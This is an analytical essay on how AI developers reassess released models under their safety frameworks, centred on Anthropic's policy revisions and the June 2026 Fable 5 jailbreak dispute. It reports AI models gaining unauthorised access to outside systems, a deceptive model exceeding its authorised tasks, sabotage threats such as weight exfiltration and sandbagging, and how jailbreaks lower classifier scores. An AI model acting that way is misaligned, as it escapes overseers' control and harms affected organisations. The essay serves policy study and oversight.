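OpenAI released GPT-5 with the safeguards it requires at its High level for biological and chemical risks. The Future of Life Institute lists these as refusal training, classifiers that run during conversations, and action against individual accounts. They would remain adequate for further gains in biology until the model approached the next level. They would do much less about a gain in hacking, so a developer has to apply the extra protection in every field where the model might cross a threshold.

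A stricter classifier also refuses more legitimate questions from biologists and security researchers, and a company may not want to accept that to guard against a danger its tests didn't find. For the highest levels, the safeguards may not be ready. Anthropic, for example, hadn't yet defined what safeguards against misuse it would require at the level above its existing ones.

It is also hard to confirm that safeguards are as strong as a developer believes. No company in the SaferAI study scored above 25% for showing that its safeguards against misuse were sufficient, and none scored above 10% for setting a numerical target, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Safeguards can also weaken as people find new jailbreaks. A developer that relies on its safeguards can test its model's abilities less often, but it has to keep testing the safeguards.

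### Rivals with the same ability

Several companies leave room to argue that their own model adds little risk if a rival's model is just as dangerous. Google may consider whether another public model at the same level has weaker safeguards. Meta's threshold applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 of its framework that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, though it also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

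This argument has some merit. If a free scaffold makes a widely downloaded open-weight model good at hacking, an attacker who loses access to a similar hosted model can switch to the open one. The Frontier Model Forum has also pointed out that fixed thresholds may disadvantage a careful company whose competitors accept lower standards.

But a developer can't use this argument to avoid retesting. It would have to show that the rival's model can do the same dangerous task with the same tools, is as easy to access, and has safeguards that are no better. It can't know this if it last tested its own model a year ago. The comparison should also include cost and ease of use, because a novice might manage with a polished hosted service but not with a model that needs rented computers and some technical skill.

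Comparing a model with its rivals can lead to a bad result even when the comparison is correct. If two companies each keep a dangerous model on the market because the other does, each can be right that withdrawing alone would achieve little, even though withdrawing together would remove the danger. Stelling and colleagues share the concern that companies could collectively weaken their standards. A company that finds a gain in its own model and expects the same gain in its rivals' models should therefore tell them, as O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023.

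### Documents and practice

The last objection, which Stelling and colleagues accept, is that a framework may be a poor record of what a company does. A company with careful staff and a short document could score lower than one with a long document that nobody follows.

Companies sometimes do more than their frameworks commit them to, and sometimes less. Under its first policy, Anthropic retested its most capable model without a clear obligation to do so. OpenAI scored 10% for looking for new risks after release, yet it investigates misuse and publishes its findings. xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of such results. Grok 4's results on hacking tests also exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the final version that August omitted those thresholds.

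A score of 0% for retesting doesn't show that a company never retests, and differences between companies' scores are weak evidence about which models are safest. This objection has less force against the argument that the frameworks have gaps, which concerns what a framework obliges a company to do. A company that retests only out of habit can stop without changing its framework or telling anyone. Outsiders can't check an unwritten practice, and California regulators can't fine a company for abandoning one. Independent testers could supply some of the missing evidence, but none of the twelve companies promised to let them publish their findings without interference.

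## 2026: what the frameworks now in force require after release

SaferAI scored the 2025 versions of the frameworks, and several have since changed. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since, most recently with version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Meta revised its framework in April. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. These companies and Google DeepMind all have some way to reassess a model's risks after pre-release testing, but they do so on different occasions.

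| Company | What leads to a new assessment | How the company allows for improvements by other people |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A published report every three to six months on all its public models | No separate trigger, though an improvement could count as evidence in the next report |
| OpenAI | New techniques, "as needed", with no fixed date | Treats a test result as a lower bound on what the model may do in use |
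| Google DeepMind | A new version with material gains, until Google retires the model or releases a more capable one | Alert thresholds, meant to give a warning before a model reaches a capability threshold |
| Meta | A change from closed to open weights | Trains the model further in dangerous fields before publishing its weights |

The free scaffold that took the hypothetical model Larch past its hacking threshold would be a hard case for all four frameworks. An outsider's scaffold isn't a new version of the model, so Google's rule, read literally, wouldn't require a reassessment. OpenAI could retest the model, but someone would have to decide that the scaffold made this necessary. Meta might learn from its extra training, before release, how capable other people could make the model, but not what a scaffold written five months later would add.

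Anthropic would have to cover Larch in its next report, but that report might not discuss hacking. The policy requires Anthropic to assess chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misalignment, which roughly means a model acting on aims that its developer didn't intend and wouldn't accept. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an online explainer, lists these as the threats Anthropic covered in August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi found it odd to leave hacking out. He understood the argument that hacking isn't catastrophic enough on its own, but thought companies have to deal with it in practice. Anthropic does release its models with safeguards against hacking, but this policy doesn't require it to assess the threat or publish an assessment.

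### Reports in place of retests

Anthropic has dropped the fourfold and six-month triggers of version 2.2. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering every model available to the public on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. In each report, Anthropic has to describe the threats, the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in place, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

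This can delay discussion of a new enhancement by months. Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July. If someone had released a powerful new scaffold on 16 July, Anthropic could have left it out of that report and first discussed it in the next one, due by mid-February 2027, almost seven months after the scaffold's release. If enhancements improve models threefold a year, as Anthropic once informally estimated, the improvement over that time would be a factor of about 1.9. The old rule wasn't much faster, because Anthropic allowed itself about a month to finish an assessment after the six-month trigger.

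The larger difference is in what Anthropic has to do when the date arrives. The old rule led to new tests of a model that had become notably more capable. Anthropic now has to include test results for each model it covers, but the results don't have to be new, and it can analyse similar models together. Larch's developer could have followed this rule in July by reporting the January test again.

In return, the new rule covers more models. Under its first policy, Anthropic regularly retested only its most capable model, whereas a risk report has to account for every public one. Older models may still get very little attention. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has nearly 60 pages before its appendix, and about one of them covers models other than Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic uses only internally. That is reasonable if weaker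 models pose the same risks to a lesser degree, but less so if an older model has weaker safeguards or somebody has found a new way to improve it.

### Updates between reports

Anthropic also has to publish an analysis between reports when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

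Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company decided whether a new model was significantly more capable by comparing it with the models in its latest risk report. Since Version 3.3, it has compared new models with every model whose relevant risks it has analysed publicly, including in a system card.

Suppose Anthropic covers model A in a February report, then releases a much stronger model B in April and analyses it in a system card. In May it releases model C, which is about as capable as B. Under version 3.1, C would need its own discussion because it is much stronger than A. Under version 3.3 it wouldn't, because Anthropic has already published an analysis of B. This avoids some repetition, but a system card can then become the baseline for later models, even though Anthropic aims to make its risk reports more thorough than its system cards.

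The revision also narrowed the rule for internal models. Under version 3.1, a significantly greater risk of any kind on Anthropic's list could bring an internal model into a report. The current rule mentions only misalignment and automated research, so a jump in an internal model's knowledge of biological weapons would not by itself bring it into a report.

Neither version has a rule for a released model that becomes more capable through other people's work. An update by Anthropic could count as a new model release, but only if the company judged the updated version significantly more capable. OpenAI's experience with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o suggests some caution about such judgements.

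### Who decides, and what they can do

Anthropic's specialists draft the risk report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

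The policy contains less about what Anthropic would do with a dangerous model that customers are already using. Version 3.4 lacks the steps in version 2.2 that led from interim measures to withdrawal. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing development or deployment to make its models safer, and it has always been free to withdraw a model. But the policy has no trigger or response plan of the kind that O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023 for an employee to follow after learning of a dangerous new ability.

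SaferAI found a similar gap in OpenAI's framework. The rollback of GPT-4o shows, however, that a company can act without a written rule.

Anthropic still promises to delay under some conditions. If it clearly leads its competitors, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all relevant competitors can make such an argument for their own models, it will delay until its safety measures match theirs. These promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. They wouldn't apply to a released model that became much better at hacking or biology without crossing that threshold.

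### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Earlier versions of its framework committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. It came to think that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged this hadn't happened yet but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations unilaterally.

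Two weeks before the rewrite took effect, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its existing threshold for automated research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Inability arguments generally face this problem, because as models approach a threshold, they plainly fail fewer tests and the developer has to rely more on its own judgement.

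Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. One participant in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled asking Anthropic employees about the company's intentions, and said almost all of them had described the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold Anthropic to. Later in the year, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk, as Zvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

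Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider criticism of the company by listing costly decisions it had made, including delaying Mythos, filtering biological content very aggressively, and supporting California's SB 53. These examples are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses for safety, but they don't replace a rule, because outsiders can't predict when the company will do so again.

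*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, is more favourable. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It values the transparency of the new reports, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding comparable measures.

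The critics have a strong case about models already in use. Anthropic gave up a retesting trigger and a written sequence of corrections, and the argument about competition doesn't explain either change. A rival's behaviour might make a long pause in training pointless, but it doesn't make it harder to run a hacking test every six months. Still, the old commitments were weaker than some critics imply, because version 2.2 already allowed an exception if competitors were less careful.

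### Thresholds that move

A developer can also affect the result of a reassessment by redefining the threshold. Anthropic changed two of its thresholds in the months before the August report.

The threshold for automated research concerns a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. In version 3.1, Anthropic compared the actual rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Since version 3.4, the actual rate also has to be double the fastest extended rate that Anthropic has seen without such help. In an invented example, the fastest past rate is 1.0, and other obstacles would have slowed progress to 0.5 without AI tools, but the tools raise it to 1.1. That could meet the condition in version 3.1 because it is more than double 0.5, but it doesn't meet the one in version 3.4 because it is below 2.0.

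Anthropic's explanation is sensible, because it wants the threshold to detect the beginning of a dramatic acceleration, and progress in this example is barely faster than before. But the new definition took effect on 8 July, only a week before the coverage date of the August report. Anyone comparing the February and August reports therefore has to check whether a difference comes from the models, the definition, or both.

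The changed threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is harder to classify. The threshold used to cover significant help in causing damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. It now includes damage comparable to COVID-19, but only if a model can replace the scarce human experts a well-funded team would otherwise need. Zvi considers replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to such weapons.

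He wants companies to honour their thresholds even when a particular case doesn't seem to warrant it, because the original idea was to agree on the response in advance. He would let a company relax a rule on good evidence, but would require much stronger evidence when a decision is pending. That seems right, particularly for released models, because a developer whose customers already depend on a model has a strong incentive to decide that the old threshold was badly drafted.

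### The rating that rose in August

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low in February to low in August. The February *Risk Report* (2026) called this threat "sabotage". The threat includes models that copy their own weights out of the company, poison the training data of later models, or quietly do poor work on safety research.

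The argument in the August report divides this risk into several kinds of misalignment. Zvi explains that Anthropic then breaks each kind into three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm not prevented

The third factor depends on monitoring. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic believes its monitoring and other safeguards prevent 95% of the harm, then learns from an incident that they prevent only 80%. Its estimate of the remaining share rises from 5% to 20%, so its estimate of the risk is four times higher. An incident can therefore affect the rating without revealing any new ability.

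On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems three times during hacking tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the incidents to a configuration error that connected the models to the real internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. They were also running without their usual safeguards against hacking.

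SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models as grounds for the higher rating. In the passage Zvi quotes, Anthropic gives a more general reason. It concludes that its individual claims would support a rating of very low, but chooses low "due to increased uncertainty". The limitations it lists help explain the uncertainty, since models might be better at hiding what they do than Anthropic believes and might recognise tests more often.

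Zvi agreed with the new rating but thought the reasoning behind it was too confident. Anthropic claimed that the risk from misalignment that someone deliberately puts into a model is low, and he pointed out that this alone would keep the total risk from being very low. He also questioned whether Anthropic would notice a misaligned model. Anthropic's tests had mistakenly had internet access about 141,000 times, and it discovered this only through a retrospective review after similar trouble at OpenAI.

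Later events supported his doubt about detection. Anthropic had searched those 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

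Anthropic notified the affected organisations, and the wider search was a substantial response, but the incidents prompted these actions, not the rating. Unlike a capability threshold, a move from "very low" to "low" requires no particular step under the policy, which defines neither term. Anthropic could raise the rating again in the next report without any rule requiring it to restrict a model.

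### Filters that weren't running

The August report also corrected an earlier conclusion about biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Constantin (2026) considers this correction more serious than the change to the misalignment rating. Since May 2025, Anthropic had released some models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models.

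About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even people in the least sophisticated group that Anthropic worries about. The cause was a software setting meant for internal use, which switched off blocking and logging, so nobody reviewed the traffic for misuse.

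When Anthropic found the problem, it had Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. This makes large-scale misuse seem unlikely, although that conclusion depends on how well Claude Sonnet 5 recognised dangerous requests.

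Anthropic therefore downgraded the verdict it had given itself in February. Fifty thousand people had been using the models without a safeguard that was part of the argument that the models were safe. A capability test wouldn't have revealed this, because the models hadn't gained any ability. But a simple weekly check might have, such as sending a forbidden request through every route into the model to confirm that the classifier blocks it.

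One point in favour of periodic reports is that, under the new policy, Anthropic must disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in its previous report and explain how they affected risk. Zvi had been sceptical about the reports but changed his mind, partly because Anthropic revealed problems that it didn't have to disclose. Delay is still a weakness, because Anthropic can generally wait until the next report to disclose that a safeguard has changed or failed, which may be months later.

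Anthropic also maintains a public roadmap of safety goals, which are targets rather than firm commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks for its biological and chemical classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. Such a system can keep testing a model's safeguards after release, but searching for jailbreaks is useful only where the classifier is switched on.

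### What outside reviewers could see

Anthropic has to obtain a full outside review of a report only when the report covers a model that Anthropic itself considers highly capable and the public version leaves out information a reader would need to judge the conclusions. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. It did not do so for the August report, and Zvi thought it should next time.

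METR nevertheless reviewed parts of both 2026 reports. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published the original review and an updated version in May, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report in line with the updated version. The outside review seems to have improved Anthropic's reasoning, though about three months after Anthropic first published it.

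The reviews of the August report varied in depth. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have removed passages or vetoed publication but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during its checks. They expected better terms in future, but a review that a company can suppress is weak protection if the company wants to hide something.

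For automated research, Anthropic shared its private report and extensive other data with METR. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a threshold concerns what a model can do, while risk also depends on its safeguards and how people use it. But Anthropic's own judgement about a related threshold determines whether a model counts as highly capable, and therefore whether outside review can become compulsory. This is an odd arrangement if experts with the same data can disagree about how close a model is to the threshold.

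METR published this review on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date. That delay is acceptable for checking a company's reasoning, but far too long for deciding how to respond to a model that gained a dangerous ability last week.

Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures. At least 200 employees receive each report without redactions, and they can flag violations anonymously. An employee might notice a missed deadline or a misleading claim months before an outside reviewer does.

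State law may add less pressure than it appears to. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but Anthropic addresses the law's specific requirements in separate compliance documents. Calvin calls Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than its main policy. If the legal duty covers only the compliance framework, California may be unable to fine Anthropic for publishing a risk report late.

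### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI had a simpler decision in September 2026 because its model had no customers yet. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

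Before release, OpenAI could stop the model with a single internal decision. No hospital or software company had built it into a product, so nobody needed a fallback or a warning. OpenAI lost time, and perhaps some revenue, but it didn't have to choose between leaving a faulty model in service and breaking its customers' applications.

If OpenAI had found the same fault in December, it could still have withdrawn the model, as it did with the GPT-4o update, but by then customers might have spent weeks building it into their products. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions can also delete files, send messages or change another company's software, and withdrawing the model doesn't reverse any of this. Customers would have to find and repair the damage themselves, possibly using records written by a deceptive agent.

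Safeguards can sometimes make a dangerous ability acceptable, but they are less suited to deception by the model itself. OpenAI relied on tighter safeguards and vetting when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, an approach suited to danger that comes mainly from certain users. Vetting customers achieves little if the model is deceptive, because it may deceive the customers. OpenAI could add software to monitor the model's actions, but it would then depend on that software to catch a fault it already knew about.

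Shelving a model works only if tests find the problem in time, and OpenAI's tests had missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o. Shelving also doesn't remove the risks inside the company. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal in June was still in testing, and the four Claude incidents also happened during tests. Someone could also steal an unreleased model's weights. A developer that keeps such a model has to secure and monitor it, and test it again before giving it new tools or more access.

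## June 2026: the withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

GPT-6.1 Astra had no customers when OpenAI shelved it. Anthropic had faced a harder case in June, when a US government order led it to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after release. The dispute was over whether a jailbreak had given the public access to a hacking ability that Anthropic already knew about and had tried to block. Nobody claimed that the model had become more capable since its release.

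### The release on 9 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use its models to find and fix software flaws. Both use the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, but Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 because it has fewer safeguards.

Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was therefore safe to release only if its safeguards worked. Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch. Its own teams, the US government, AISI and several private groups spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour.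 Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the safeguards were stricter than it would like and would sometimes block harmless requests.

In most sensitive fields, users could see when Fable 5 handed a blocked request to a weaker model. The safeguards for requests related to developing competing AI models were hidden. In a post about the launch, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's plan to let Fable 5 keep answering these requests but quietly make it less effective, for instance by altering the prompt or the model's internal calculations. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison believed Anthropic had never announced silent interventions of this kind before. Within days, Anthropic made these safeguards visible too.

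Hidden safeguards make it harder to monitor a model from outside, because a tester who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the developer has weakened it. A visible refusal removes that doubt, but attackers can also use it to learn when to try a different wording.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

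*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

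On Friday, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours trying to persuade the company, but a source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The order required Anthropic to get a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

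### The government's reasons

The Commerce Department didn't publish the order or explain it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out. Outsiders have had to piece together the department's case for the order from officials' remarks and news reports.

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) quotes a claim by David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, that the jailbreak breached the guardrails between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. Sacks said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of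 safety.

Other officials objected to the company's attitude as much as to the flaw. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that one official spoke of "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

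Officials had begun to distrust Anthropic weeks earlier. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a reprinted Washington Post story, reports that they had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, then learned that about 50 more already had it. Officials said Anthropic took days to name them, and they suspected that one, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. A person close to Anthropic replied that the company had quickly cut off that firm and hadn't withheld its name. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that the White House suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this in the talks about the jailbreak.

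If these reports are right, the jailbreak was only part of the reason for the order, which would help explain why it banned foreign users. Such a ban is a poor response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal can use one just as easily. It makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about who overseas had access to the model.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

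Anthropic later tested this more thoroughly and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

Anthropic also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. This follows if every model has narrow jailbreaks, as many security experts think all current models do. But an administration official told Axios that the government saw no similar threat in models below the level of Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. Under that rule, companies could keep selling weaker models, but every new leading model would risk a recall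 whenever someone found a flaw. Anthropic's warning was therefore reasonable for companies at the frontier, though too broad for the whole industry.

The company said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

### Where outside experts stood

Many security experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what any defender would ask. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter urging the government to lift the order. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that they argued the order took good tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They also wrote that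 Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 is better than any other model.

Critics in AI policy worried more about the precedent. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that developers might become less open with the government about their models (Nolan, 2026). That would be a serious problem, because most of the monitoring governments rely on starts with what developers choose to tell them.

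The government had less outside support, though some experts partly backed it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that the public record gave officials some basis for fearing use by foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called for independent testing instead of reliance on companies' blog posts. His point partly applies here. Outsiders had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but Anthropic ran the later comparison with weaker models itself, and Moussouris received Amazon's report from Anthropic.

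The legal basis for the order was weaker. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests legislators thought the department lacked that power. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

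### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government knew who would be using it.

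On 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day but was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for the other Glasswing partners.

Fable 5 returned with a new safeguard classifier, which Anthropic had trained in close cooperation with the government to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

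A block rate of 99% leaves room for persistence. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 69 times would have an even chance of getting through at least once:

1 − 0.99^69 ≈ 0.50

Real attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that catches a prompt once will usually catch it again. Dozens of blocked requests from one account should also attract attention. More importantly, the figure applies only to Amazon's technique, and a different one might work better.

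Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, although the government had earlier found the old ones inadequate. Frontier models differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the same attacks, run on four frontier models, produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest but none in the two strongest. An attacker who fails with one model may therefore succeed with another.

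With the new classifier, Fable 5 now passes the requests in Amazon's report to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's tests. Someone who repeated the experiment might therefore get much the same answer from the weaker model, unless that model's own safeguards prevented it. Rerouting the requests still achieves its purpose of withholding any ability that Opus 4.8 lacks, but the classifier probably did more to settle the dispute than to protect anyone from the vulnerabilities Amazon found.

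### Why a classifier blocks harmless requests

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, notes the price of the repair, which is that Fable 5 now blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic accepted this because a classifier can't see what a user intends. It can only estimate the probability *p* that a request is harmful, and the developer has to choose a cut-off. If answering a harmful request does damage *H* and blocking a harmless one costs *B*, blocking is the better choice when

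*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If answering a harmful request is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the best cut-off is a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, so the classifier should block even a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model reduces *B*, because the user still gets an answer. If *B* falls to a tenth of its original value, the best cut-off falls to about 1 in 10,000.

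Anthropic blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also makes jailbreaks less useful. Suppose a classifier scores how dangerous requests are from 0 to 100 and gives one a 65, but a jailbreak disguises the request and lowers its score to 45. The disguised request gets through if the classifier blocks scores above 55, but not if it blocks scores above 30. The same jailbreak would get a request that normally scores 40 past the lower cut-off, but that request was probably harmless.

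Anthropic puts Amazon's finding in this last group, which it calls minor jailbreaks. More serious jailbreaks unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal jailbreaks unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours.

This description fits most, but not all, of what Amazon found. When Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block, it classed finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find as low risk, but classed developing exploits as high risk and said Fable 5 should block it. Amazon's researchers had obtained one working demonstration of an exploit. Haiku 4.5 could have written the same code, so the practical harm was small, but the safeguards had still let through a kind of output they were supposed to stop.

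### Scoring the jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (Informational) through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4 (Critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

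According to SecurityBrief UK, the level is the sum of the scores on four criteria. The table applies these criteria to Amazon's jailbreak, first as Anthropic describes it and then on a more pessimistic reading. The scores in the last column are rough estimates.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Anthropic's account | A more worried reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have | 0, because weaker models can do the same | 3 or 4 out of 4, because the technique might also find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find |
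| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets and kinds of attack | Not needed | Fairly high, because it found several vulnerabilities and might work on other software |
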